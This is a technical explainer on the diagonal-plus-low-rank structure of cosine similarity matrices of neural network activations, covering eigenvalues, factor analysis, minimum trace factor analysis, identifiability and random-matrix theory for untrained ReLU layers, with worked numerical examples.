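# Diagonal-plus-low-rank structure in cosine similarity matrices of neural network representations

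## What a similarity matrix shows and what the pattern looks like

A cosine similarity matrix is a square table showing how closely each pair of vectors in a set points in the same direction. Researchers compute these matrices from a neural network's internal activity and plot them as heatmaps. The heatmaps commonly show a bright diagonal line over a background that is either nearly uniform or divided into blocks. The background is often regular enough that a few numbers per row can reproduce most of it. In those cases, the matrix is close to a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank matrix.

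Blocks in the matrix may mean that the network groups its inputs by topic, but the choice of inputs or a preprocessing step can produce a very similar pattern.

### Vectors, cosines and eigenvalues

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a language model, each layer produces one for every token (a word or piece of a word). The vector has 768 entries in Mamba-130M, a small language model, and several thousand in larger models.

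The cosine similarity of two activation vectors is their inner product (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) divided by both their lengths. The division removes the effect of length, so the similarity depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) vectors, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Stacking n activation vectors as rows gives a matrix X. Their Gram matrix is the n-by-n table of all their inner products, XXᵀ, where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped. If we first scale each row to length one, the Gram matrix is the cosine similarity matrix S.

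Each diagonal entry of S is the cosine of a vector with itself, which is always 1, so a bright diagonal appears for any network. It is more informative to measure how much of that 1 comes from directions the vectors share. To do this, S can be split into L + D, where L is the low-rank component accounted for by a few shared directions and D is the diagonal component that remains. If a diagonal entry of L is 0.9, then nine tenths of that vector's squared length lies along directions it shares with others, and the remaining tenth is specific to that vector.

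A symmetric table has rank one if the entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th numbers in a single list, up to an overall factor. The rank of any symmetric table is the smallest number of rank-one tables that add up to it, and a low-rank table is one for which this number is small. An eigenvector of S is a list u of n numbers that S only rescales, so that Su = λu, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. S has n mutually orthogonal eigenvectors of length 1. Each generates a rank-one table, and these tables, weighted by their eigenvalues, add up to S. The rank of S is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. No eigenvalue of S is negative, and the eigenvalues sum to n because the diagonal entries do.

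Real data rarely produce eigenvalues of exactly zero, so people use "low-rank" more loosely. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) call a representation low-rank when a few large eigenvalues dominate its Gram matrix. A common approximate measure of rank is the participation ratio, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*). Adding a tiny nonzero eigenvalue barely changes the participation ratio but raises the strict rank by one.

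### Inputs, concepts and layers

Papers plot similarity tables over quite different things, and the diagonal does not have the same standing in all of them.

Most often the rows are inputs, or tokens. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) ran ten unrelated sentences (on cats, quantum mechanics, stock markets and so on) through Mamba-130M. They first compared the network's final states, the running summaries that this architecture carries from token to token. The off-diagonal cosines averaged 0.9999, and the heatmap is one solid colour with no visible diagonal. When they instead averaged the network's outputs over the tokens of each sentence (mean pooling), the average cosine was 0.453, with a wide spread. But they report a mean of 0.9966 for the same mean-pooled outputs on 1,500 sentence pairs from STS-B, a benchmark of sentence similarity, so the sample matters a good deal. Many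 STS-B pairs do resemble each other, though that seems unlikely to account for a gap of this size. The general tendency of unrelated inputs to have high cosines is called anisotropy.

The rows can also be directions that represent concepts. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average over all emotions. In the matrix of cosines between the resulting vectors, fear and anxiety have a high cosine, and joy and sadness have a negative one. The matrix has no uniform positive background because the subtraction removed what all 171 vectors had in common. The largest component accounts for 26% of the variance and correlates with human ratings of how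 pleasant an emotion is (r = 0.81). The second largest accounts for 15% and correlates with ratings of how intense the emotion is (r = 0.66).

A third sort of table compares layers. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) does this directly by stacking the vectors from 33 layers of the language model OLMo-2, and finds three or four dominant eigenvalues in their Gram matrix. But layers of different models have vectors with different numbers of dimensions and no common coordinates, so the usual approach is to compare their similarity structures. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. CKA subtracts each layer's average activation vector, computes the two layers' Gram matrices over the same inputs, and takes the cosine between the matrices as if each were one long vector.

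Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used a different score. For each of 2,048 web texts, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations at a given layer, then counted how many of these neighbours two layers shared. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten. Across 24 models from several companies, the table for every pair of models had a bright diagonal, meaning that layers at the same relative depth shared the most neighbours.

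That diagonal is a finding, because the rows and columns come from different models and the arithmetic doesn't force them to agree. Nor does it force a diagonal in another table by Sofroniew and colleagues, which compares emotion vectors with the activations for twelve scenarios, each written to evoke one emotion without naming it. It is therefore worth checking whether row i and column i are the same vector before interpreting a diagonal.

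### A worked example

Take five vectors of length one. Each consists of a part that all five share and a private part, and the private parts are orthogonal to the shared part and to one another. If the shared part accounts for a fraction c of the squared length, then vector i is √c·s + √(1−c)·pᵢ, where s and all the pᵢ have length one. For two different vectors every product that involves a private part vanishes, and the cosine is c. So S has 1 on the diagonal and c everywhere else:

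S = cJ + (1−c)I

Here J is the matrix filled with ones, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. L is cJ, which has rank one, and D is (1−c)I.

When c = 0.6, each row of S sums to 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. Multiplying S by the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) gives these row sums, so that list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3.4. When S is multiplied by (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), the shared 0.6 cancels, and the result is the same list times 0.4. The same happens for any list that sums to zero. There are four independent lists of this kind, so the eigenvalues are 3.4 once and 0.4 four times. Statisticians call S an equicorrelation matrix. In *The Double-Constant Matrix, Centering Matrix and Equicorrelation Matrix*, O'Neill (2021) derives the general rule that an n × n matrix of this form has eigenvalue 1 + (n−1)c once and 1−c the other n−1 times.

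Even this small case is easy to misread. The strict rank of S is five, although its background has rank one. The participation ratio is 25/12.2, or about 2.05, which matches neither rank. The top eigenvalue is 68% of the total, while the shared part is only 60%, because the private parts add 0.4 to the top eigenvalue. The top eigenvalue also grows with the number of vectors. With 1,000 vectors and the same c, it is 600.4, while the others are still 0.4.

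At c = 1, the matrix is all ones and has rank one, which is nearly true of the Mamba states above. At c = 0, it is the identity. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) describes the same two extremes for a language model's states as it writes a response. It interprets low rank as a sign that the response is coherent, and a matrix close to a scaled identity as a sign that it is uncertain.

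Exactly orthogonal private parts are an idealisation, and they are impossible when there are more tokens than entries per vector. The rank of a Gram matrix cannot exceed the number of entries per vector, so a table for 10,000 tokens of a model with 768 entries has at least 9,232 eigenvalues equal to zero. Random private parts are a more realistic assumption. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, write each token's vector as μ + σε, where μ is a shared mean direction and ε is random noise in d dimensions. By their formula, the expected cosine between two single tokens is about ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + σ²d), which is again the shared fraction of the squared length. They simulated this with d = 4,096, ‖μ‖ = 10 and σ = 1, which gives an expected cosine of 0.024 between single tokens. When each vector is the average of 100 tokens, the noise shrinks but μ does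 not, and the expected cosine rises to 0.71.

Blocks appear in the matrix when the vectors are grouped by topic. Suppose there are six vectors, three on topic A and three on topic B. The part shared by all six still makes up 0.6 of each vector's squared length, but the remaining 0.4, which was all private, is now split equally between a topic part and a private part. All these parts are orthogonal, so two vectors on the same topic have cosine 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and two on different topics have cosine 0.6.

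| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Archakov and Hansen (2020), in *A Canonical Representation of Block Matrices*, show that a matrix with K blocks reduces to a K-by-K matrix. Here, S reduces to a two-by-two matrix with 2.6 on the diagonal and 1.8 off it. Its eigenvalues, 4.4 and 0.8, are also eigenvalues of S. The other four eigenvalues of S are all 0.2 and come from the vectors' private components. The eigenvector for 4.4 gives all six vectors equal weight. The eigenvector for 0.8 is positive on topic A and negative on topic B, which produces the block pattern.

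The background has three parts (the shared part, topic A and topic B), but L has rank two because the parts occur in only two combinations, shared plus A and shared plus B. No table of cosines can separate them further. The eigenvectors also don't always match the parts as closely as they do here. With four vectors on topic A and two on topic B, the top eigenvector gives each A vector about a tenth more weight than each B vector, so it mixes "shared" and "topic".

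A bright band along the diagonal can also arise with almost no private part. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku over tokens at each position in a line of text, from 1 to 150 characters. The cosines among the 150 averages form a wide diagonal band with fainter stripes on either side, because nearby counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have negative cosines, and counts further still have positive ones again. The vectors lie along a curve in a low-dimensional space, with six components capturing 95% of the variance, so the band comes from L. Putting the rows and columns in the same random order is a quick test, because it scatters this kind of band but leaves a true diagonal in place.

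### The same eigenvalues from the side of the neurons

Each entry of S compares two inputs. Each entry of the uncentred covariance XᵀX/n measures how strongly two neurons are active together. The two matrices usually differ in size, but their nonzero eigenvalues are the same up to a factor of n. Multiplying both sides of XXᵀu = λu by Xᵀ gives XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu), so when λ is nonzero, Xᵀu is an eigenvector of XᵀX/n with eigenvalue λ/n.

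Each component therefore gives both a pattern over inputs, u, and a direction in activation space, Xᵀu, which is a weighted sum of the activation vectors. In the five-vector example, the top component weights all the vectors equally, so its direction is that of their average. The average is close to the shared part s but not identical to it, because averaging doesn't completely remove the private parts. The cosine between the average and s is 0.94 for five vectors and 0.9997 for a thousand.

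Computing a covariance normally starts with centring, which means subtracting the average vector from every vector. In the five-vector example, this removes the eigenvalue of 3.4 and leaves the four eigenvalues of 0.4, so the participation ratio rises from 2.05 to 4. A dimension count therefore depends heavily on whether the data are centred. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, centres its text embeddings before counting dimensions and notes that the mean direction otherwise dominates the spectrum.

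Scaling the vectors in X to compute S discards their lengths. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) points out that two sets of vectors have the same Gram matrix exactly when a rotation or reflection maps one onto the other. S therefore contains no information about which neurons were active or what any direction does in the rest of the network.

We built the worked example from known parts. With a similarity matrix from a real network, we have to work out why the vectors share anything, how many components the shared part has, and what those components mean, if anything. The eigenvalues help mainly with the number of components, and even that number depends on how we divide the diagonal between L and D.

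## What the split into two parts can identify

In S = L + D, D is zero off the diagonal, so L and S have the same off-diagonal entries. The unknowns are the n diagonal entries of L, the shared fractions. Each determines the matching entry of D, because the two add up to 1. Finding the split therefore means choosing the diagonal of L so that L has low rank. In the worked examples we chose the shared fractions ourselves. For a real network we have to infer them from the off-diagonal cosines, which sometimes allow several answers and sometimes only a useless one.

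### Factor analysis and principal component analysis

Statisticians call this problem factor analysis. It began with Spearman (1904), *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, which compared schoolboys' results in Classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two pitches apart. Spearman argued that one common "Function" accounted for all the correlations, and that everything else about a subject was specific to it. If so, the correlation between two subjects is the product of two numbers, one for each subject, and any two columns of the correlation table are proportional. The data fit this fairly closely, with music's correlations with the four school subjects being 0.95, 0.88, 0.94 and 1.13 times those of pitch. Spearman left the diagonal out of the comparison because it "is no measure of the central Function".

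The modern model allows r common factors. To apply it to a similarity matrix, let the activation vectors take the place of the school subjects and the network's neurons take the place of the pupils. Vector i is then

aᵢ₁s₁ + … + aᵢᵣsᵣ + private part,

where s₁ to sᵣ are orthogonal shared directions of length one and the numbers aᵢₖ, called loadings, give the amount of each direction in the vector. If the private parts are orthogonal to the shared directions and to one another, then S = AAᵀ + D, where A is the n-by-r table of loadings. (Factor analysis normally also subtracts each variable's mean, which here would be the average of a vector's own entries. Cosine similarity omits this step.)

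With one factor and three variables, the loadings follow directly from the correlations. *Tutorial for Bayesian Factor Models* (Dunson and Crainiceanu, 2026) gives the formula, which in our notation is a₁² = S₁₂S₁₃/S₂₃. If inputs 1 and 2 have cosine 0.81 and each has cosine 0.27 with input 3, the shared fractions are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.09, so almost all of input 3 is private.

Principal component analysis (PCA) instead uses the leading eigenvectors of S, which give the rank-r table closest to S when every entry counts, including the diagonal. If all the vectors have the same private fraction, D is a multiple of the identity, so it raises every eigenvalue by the same amount and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, as in the five-vector example. But if the private fractions differ, PCA gives too much weight to the inputs with large private parts. For example, if three inputs have loading 0.9 on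 a single component and a fourth has loading 0.3, the fourth should get 0.33 times the weight of each of the others, but the top eigenvector of S gives it 0.46 times.

One common remedy is to set the diagonal to zero before computing eigenvectors. This doesn't change the eigenvectors of a cosine matrix, because it only subtracts the identity. *Heteroskedastic PCA* (Zhang, Cai and Wu, 2018) uses the zero diagonal as a starting point. Its algorithm, HeteroPCA, finds the best rank-r approximation to the matrix, replaces the matrix's diagonal with that of the approximation, and repeats. In the four-input example, the relative weight of the fourth input falls from 0.46 to 0.38 to 0.35 and continues towards 0.33.

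How much this matters depends on how many inputs share a component. Zhang and colleagues quote a standard result that PCA's error is at most a constant times the departure of D from a multiple of the identity, divided by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of L. In a cosine matrix, the entries of D lie between 0 and 1, while the eigenvalue of a component that many inputs share grows with the number of inputs. So PCA should get a background common to a thousand inputs nearly right, but it may misestimate components that only a handful of inputs share.

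### Counting parameters

A split with r components has nr loadings and n diagonal entries of D. Rotating the shared directions changes r(r−1)/2 of these numbers without changing S, so the effective number of parameters is

n + nr − r(r−1)/2.

*Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) uses this count as the dimension of the set of matrices that the model can produce, capped at n(n+1)/2, the number of free entries in a symmetric n-by-n matrix. For ten inputs and six components, the count is 10 + 60 − 15 = 55, which equals the number of free entries, 10 × 11/2 = 55. Fixing the diagonal of S at 1 removes ten parameters and ten free entries, leaving 45 parameters for 45 cosines.

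A close fit at that rank is no evidence of six shared directions, since the model has one adjustable number for every number it has to fit. The rank at which this happens is the Ledermann bound, which *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) gives as

(2n + 1 − √(8n + 1))/2.

It equals 6 for n = 10, about 86 for n = 100 and about 956 for n = 1,000, so the warning applies mainly to small matrices. With a thousand inputs, five components have only 4,990 free loadings, after allowing for rotation, to fit 499,500 cosines, so a good fit is informative about the matrix.

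The split is usually unique below the bound. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 proof by Bekker and ten Berge that D is unique for almost all loadings when there are fewer parameters than free entries. Exactly at the bound, the split may not be unique. Wilson and Worcester noticed in 1939 that with six variables and three factors, two different diagonals typically fit the same matrix equally well.

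"Almost all" excludes some cases that are quite likely to come up with real inputs. Sturma and colleagues note that each factor has to affect at least three variables, however favourable the overall count. Suppose a component occurs in only two inputs and gives them a cosine of 0.5. Its loadings could both be about 0.71, or they could be 0.5 and 1, because the cosine fixes only their product. In a matrix of sentences and their translations, for example, the cosines don't determine how much of each sentence belongs to the content that only the pair shares.

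The equations can also have a solution that no set of vectors could produce. Spearman's correlations are 0.66 between Classics and pitch, 0.63 between Classics and music, and 0.40 between pitch and music. The three-variable formula then gives Classics a shared fraction of 0.66 × 0.63/0.40 = 1.04 and a private fraction of −0.04. Statisticians call a zero or negative private fraction a Heywood case. Li and Shkolnik (2024), in *On Minimum Trace Factor Analysis*, say that one of the most common causes is trying to extract more factors than there are. Sampling error can also cause one, and may well have done so here. *Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis* (2025) cites simulations in which Heywood cases made the loadings less precise and biased the estimated factor scores upwards, so they affect more than the private fraction itself.

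### Minimum trace factor analysis

The natural way to find the split would be to search for the diagonal that gives L the lowest rank. Rank jumps from one whole number to the next, which makes the search hard. Minimum trace factor analysis (MTFA), an idea from the 1940s, replaces the rank of L with its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries:

minimise tr(L) subject to S = L + D, with L positive semidefinite and D diagonal.

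Positive semidefinite means that L has no negative eigenvalues, or equivalently that L is the Gram matrix of some set of vectors. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so minimising it tends to push small eigenvalues to zero. Since the trace of S is always n, MTFA also makes the sum of the private parts as large as possible. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and standard software can solve it. If a solution exists, it is unique.

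MTFA can have a unique solution that differs from the L and D that actually produced the matrix. *Diagonal and Low-Rank Matrix Decompositions, Correlation Matrices, and Ellipsoid Fitting* (Saunderson, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2012) shows that whether MTFA recovers the true L and D depends only on the column space of L, the set of all patterns over inputs that can be made by combining its columns. The sizes of the components and the entries of D make no difference.

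Their main condition uses the coherence of the column space, which is the largest value of ‖Peᵢ‖² over all i, where P is the projection onto the column space and eᵢ is the list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Coherence lies between r/n and 1, and measures how close the column space comes to containing some eᵢ, a pattern that involves only one input. If it is below 1/2, MTFA recovers L and D exactly, whatever D is. No higher threshold would work, because for every value above 1/2 there is a column space with that coherence on which MTFA fails.

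When L consists of equal blocks, as in the six-vector topic example, a block of k inputs has coherence 1/k. Each of the two topics in that example has three inputs, so its coherence is 1/3, which is below the threshold of 1/2. A topic with two inputs would be exactly at the threshold. A topic with one input would have coherence 1, which is above it. This problem is not specific to MTFA, because a direction that occurs in only one input is by definition part of that input's private component.

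The exact test for a single component is more lenient. MTFA succeeds if and only if no input's loading is larger in absolute value than the sum of the others' absolute values. Suppose one input has loading 0.9 and three others have 0.2 each, which sum to only 0.6. The true L has rank one, with shared fractions 0.81, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04 and a trace of 0.93. MTFA instead returns the diagonal 0.54, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, because it fits the same cosines with a smaller trace, 0.84. This understates the shared part of the dominant input by a third and more than doubles that of the others. The result also has rank three, so someone who took the rank as the number of components would report two that don't exist.

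If the component also occurs with loading 0.2 in two more inputs, the smaller loadings sum to 1.0 and MTFA recovers the split exactly. The coherence is still about 0.8, so a coherence above 1/2 is a reason to check whether MTFA fails, but does not prove that it does.

Few column spaces fail if the components are spread over the inputs at random. Saunderson and colleagues proved that MTFA recovers most random subspaces whose dimension is somewhat below n/2. The true limit is much higher. Misiakiewicz and Wen (2026) proved in *The sharp SAT/UNSAT phase transition in random ellipsoid fitting* that, for large n, recovery almost always succeeds when n − r is above 2√n and almost always fails when it is below. For 1,000 inputs, the limit is near rank 937.

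Their proof addresses whether an ellipsoid centred on the origin can pass exactly through n random points in n − r dimensions, a problem that Saunderson and colleagues had shown to be equivalent. *Universality and sharp thresholds for ellipsoid fitting* (2026) explains the limit by counting. An ellipsoid in m dimensions has about m²/2 adjustable numbers, which suggests that it can pass through m²/2 points. Requiring the surface to be an ellipsoid rather than another quadratic surface halves this to m²/4. With m = n − r, setting m²/2 equal to n gives the Ledermann bound on r, and setting m²/4 equal to n gives the limit of 937.

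These guarantees all assume that S is exactly a low-rank matrix plus a diagonal one. Li and Shkolnik stress an old result of Shapiro's that, for almost every symmetric matrix, the L that MTFA returns has rank at least equal to the Ledermann bound. So if the background of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has five components and we add even slight noise to the cosines, MTFA will almost certainly return an L of rank 956 or more. Plain MTFA is therefore nearly useless for counting components in measured activations, although the leading eigenvectors of its L may still be good. Li and Shkolnik instead let L + D differ from S by a limited amount while keeping the trace small. How much error to allow is then a statistical choice, and it determines what rank to report.

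### More vectors than dimensions

Similarity matrices of network activations often have another problem, which no algorithm can get round. Recall that S has rank at most d when the vectors have d entries each. When n exceeds d, some list x of n numbers, not all zero, satisfies Xᵀx = 0, where X has the unit-length activation vectors as its rows. Then xᵀSx = 0 as well. But if S = L + D,

xᵀSx = xᵀLx + D₁₁x₁² + … + Dₙₙxₙ².

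If L is positive semidefinite and every diagonal entry of D is positive, the right-hand side is greater than zero. So when n is greater than d, no exact split can meet both conditions.

If we allow zeros in D but no negative entries, every term on the right of the same equation must be zero, so Dᵢᵢ = 0 wherever xᵢ ≠ 0. This means an input has no private part if its vector is a linear combination of the other vectors. With more vectors than dimensions, that normally applies to all of them, which leaves D = 0 and L = S. MTFA as stated above allows negative entries in D, so it may return a different split, but then some private parts are negative.

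The limit takes effect gradually as n approaches d. In any exact split without negative entries, Dᵢᵢ can be no larger than the squared distance from vector i to the space that the other vectors span. For random unit vectors with no shared part, this squared distance averages 1 − (n−1)/d. Mamba-130M's vectors have 768 entries, so the average private part of a random vector can be at most 87% of its squared length for 100 inputs and 35% for 500, and it is zero from 769 inputs on. In an exact split, most of the squared length of 500 unrelated vectors would therefore count as shared.

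For this reason, a large similarity matrix can only be approximately diagonal plus low-rank. The private parts overlap a little, so the off-diagonal entries of S contain small cosines that belong to neither L nor D. In 768 dimensions, these cosines are typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, in size.

Methods that assume an exact model can fail here. Factor analysis is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the loadings and private parts that make the data most probable. *Computation of the Maximum Likelihood estimator in low-rank Factor Analysis* (2018) shows that the fit may have no optimum when S lacks full rank. Two identical inputs are enough to cause this, because a component confined to that pair explains both vectors completely, and the likelihood grows without limit as their private parts shrink to zero. Repeated tokens can easily produce such pairs at a network's first layer,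 so duplicates are worth removing before fitting.

Treating the neurons as the variables and the inputs as the observations can avoid the limit. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits factor models to language-model activations this way, with a separate model for each region of activation space. With more tokens than neurons, the covariance matrix can have full rank, and a strictly positive D is possible. But that D contains the variance specific to each neuron, not to each input. So although S and the uncentred neuron covariance share their nonzero eigenvalues up to a factor of n, splitting off a diagonal gives different results for the two matrices.

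### A subspace without axes

Even a unique L leaves its components undetermined. Let Q be any r-by-r rotation, so that QQᵀ = I. Replacing the loadings A with AQ gives

(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ = L.

Rotating the loadings doesn't change the similarities, so L determines the subspace that the shared directions span but not which directions within it are the components. PCA picks particular axes by requiring them to be orthogonal, both as patterns over inputs and as directions in activation space, and ordering them by size. These criteria are a convention, and a network's features need not satisfy them.

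Suppose there are six inputs and two features, and the features have orthogonal directions in activation space. Inputs 1 and 2 contain only feature 1, and inputs 5 and 6 contain only feature 2, each with loading 0.8. Inputs 3 and 4 contain both features, with loading 0.6 on each. The rest of each vector is private to that input. The cosines are 0.64 between inputs with the same single feature, 0.48 between a single-feature input and one with both, 0.72 between inputs 3 and 4, and 0 between inputs with different single features.

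The eigenvalues of S are 3.04, 1.64, 0.36, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.28, so there are clearly two components. The table compares the rescaled leading eigenvectors with the features.

| Inputs | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum of features | First eigenvector | Difference of features | Second eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 0 | 0 |
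| 5 and 6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.8 | −0.80 |

The first eigenvector is nearly the sum of the two features and the second is their difference, so neither is itself a feature. The discrepancy in the first comes from the unequal private parts, the PCA error described above. In this example the two features can occur together, and there is no scale running from feature 2 to feature 1, but someone who inspected the inputs at either end of the second component would probably describe it as one.

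The eigenvectors take this form because the features overlap in inputs 3 and 4 and are equally strong. In general, let p and q be the sums of squared loadings for features 1 and 2, with p larger than q, and c the sum of the products of their loadings. The leading eigenvector of L is at an angle of ½ arctan(2c/(p−q)) from feature 1. In the example, p and q are both 2, c is 0.72 and the angle takes its limiting value of 45 degrees. With p = 3 and q = 1, the angle would be 18 degrees, so the top component would look much more like feature 1. The eigenvectors of L are the features themselves only if c is zero and p and q differ.

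For neural networks, the ambiguity goes beyond rotation. Factor analysis assumes that the shared directions are orthogonal, but a network's features need not be. If the directions can meet at any angle, any invertible mixing of the components leaves L unchanged, provided the angles change to match.

Choosing axes therefore requires an assumption beyond the similarities themselves. One option is to assume sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from many inputs. Sturma and colleagues give conditions under which a known pattern of zeros determines every loading up to the sign of each factor. In the six-input example, the rotation with the most zero loadings gives the true features. *ICA Lens* (2026) applies a related idea to language-model activations. It uses independent component analysis to look for directions whose activations are far from Gaussian, such as those that respond strongly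 to a few inputs and hardly at all to the rest. The less Gaussian directions tended to need less context to activate, which made them easier to explain from the inputs that activated them most.

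## Theory: why random data and untrained networks produce the pattern

The algebra so far applies to any set of vectors. Random vectors and the activations of untrained networks also give a bright diagonal over a low-rank background, and in these cases theory predicts the size of each part.

### Random vectors are almost orthogonal

The cosine between two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions is zero on average and about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 when d = 4,096. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) point out in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* that an untrained transformer (the architecture of most language models) starts from vectors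 like these, because its token embeddings are random.

On a heatmap, S for a thousand such vectors is indistinguishable from the identity. Its eigenvalues are quite different. The identity has every eigenvalue equal to 1, whereas the average squared eigenvalue of S is the sum of all its squared entries divided by n, which comes to about 1 + n/d. The eigenvalues therefore have a variance of about n/d around their mean of 1. With 1,024 vectors in 4,096 dimensions they run from about 0.25 to 2.25, and with 4,096 vectors from about 0 to 4. Each cosine is tiny, but there are millions of them. (The formula for these limits matters for estimating the rank, and comes up again there.)

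Two matrices can agree closely in every entry and still have different eigenvalues. The operator norm, which is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between them, is a stricter measure of distance. If it is small, their corresponding eigenvalues are close, and so are their eigenvectors for any eigenvalue that is well separated from the others.

### El Karoui's theorem

Neural networks apply nonlinear functions to their inputs, which changes the cosines. *The Spectrum of Kernel Random Matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) gives the basic result about such changes. Under certain assumptions, the result applies to the n-by-n matrix M whose entry for vectors i and j is f(xᵢ·xⱼ/d), for a fixed function f.

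- The number of vectors n and the dimension d grow in proportion.
- The vectors are independent, and each is Σ^½y, where the entries of y are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and slightly more than four finite moments.
- The largest eigenvalue of the covariance Σ stays bounded, and τ = tr(Σ)/d, the average variance per entry, approaches a limit.
- The function f has three continuous derivatives near 0 and one near that limit.

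Then the operator norm of the difference between M and the following matrix goes to zero:

(f(0) + f″(0)·tr(Σ²)/(2d²))·J + f′(0)·XXᵀ/d + v·I, with v = f(τ) − f(0) − f′(0)τ.

J is again the all-ones matrix. The three terms are a uniform background, a scaled copy of the original Gram matrix, and an extra diagonal.

The proof uses the Taylor series f(0) + f′(0)x + ½f″(0)x² + …, which converges quickly off the diagonal because the inner products xᵢ·xⱼ/d are about 1/√d in size. The constant gives J and the linear term gives the Gram matrix. Cubic terms have size d^(−3/2), too small to matter even when there are n² of them. The quadratic terms are harder to handle. Each is only about 1/d, but squares are never negative, so they add up. An n-by-n matrix filled with 1/d has an eigenvalue of n/d, which does not vanish. El Karoui shows that the average of the quadratic terms contributes the small correction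 to the weight on J, and that their fluctuations around this average vanish in operator norm.

The expansion around zero may be inaccurate on the diagonal, because the inner products there are not small. Each xᵢ·xᵢ/d is the vector's squared length divided by d, which is close to τ. The true entry is about f(τ), while the first two terms of the expansion give f(0) + f′(0)τ, and v is the difference. All the vectors have nearly the same length, so this difference is nearly the same for every diagonal entry, and the correction is approximately v times the identity.

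How smooth f must be depends on the result one wants to prove. *The Spectrum of Random Kernel Matrices* (Do and Vu, 2012) considers vectors scaled to length about one and assumes only that f is differentiable at 0 and continuous at 1. But its result describes the overall histogram of eigenvalues, which a single large eigenvalue doesn't affect, so the J term drops out of the formula.

The approximation fails when the function applied to the cosines jumps at zero, as when someone replaces each cosine with its sign to get a cleaner heatmap. *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices* (Cheng and Singer, 2012) covers this case. By its formula, the linear term accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of the entries. The other 36% has the eigenvalue distribution of a symmetric matrix of independent random numbers, so taking signs adds its own noise.

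### One random ReLU layer

A ReLU layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with zero. Let the weights be independent Gaussian numbers, let there be no biases (constants added before the nonlinearity), and let the layer be very wide. The cosine between two outputs then depends only on the cosine c between the two inputs. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, give an integral for this dependence that holds for any nonlinearity, and for ReLU it works out as

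f(c) = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π.

Here f(0) = 1/π = 0.318, f′(0) = 0.5 and f(1) = 1, which leaves 1 − 0.318 − 0.5 = 0.182 for the extra diagonal. If S₀ is the similarity matrix of nearly orthogonal random inputs and S₁ that of the outputs, then

S₁ ≈ 0.318 J + 0.5 S₀ + 0.182 I.

The quadratic correction to the first weight is only 0.16/d.

The 0.318 arises because ReLU outputs are never negative. For two orthogonal inputs, the numbers entering a given neuron are independent. If these numbers have variance 1, the outputs average 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and their squares average 0.5. The expected product of the two outputs is then 0.399² = 0.159, which gives a cosine of 0.159/0.5 = 0.318. The shared component is therefore the layer's mean activation. Multiplying by random weights does not contribute to it, because a random Gaussian linear map roughly preserves cosines, as *Can LLMs Reason Over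 Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?* (2025) proves.

With 1,000 unrelated inputs, S₁ has one eigenvalue of about 319, nearly a third of the total. The inputs and weights have no structure, so this component is entirely an artefact of the architecture. Centring removes almost all of it. The same calculation shows that, without biases, an activation function whose average output is zero, such as tanh, creates no uniform background.

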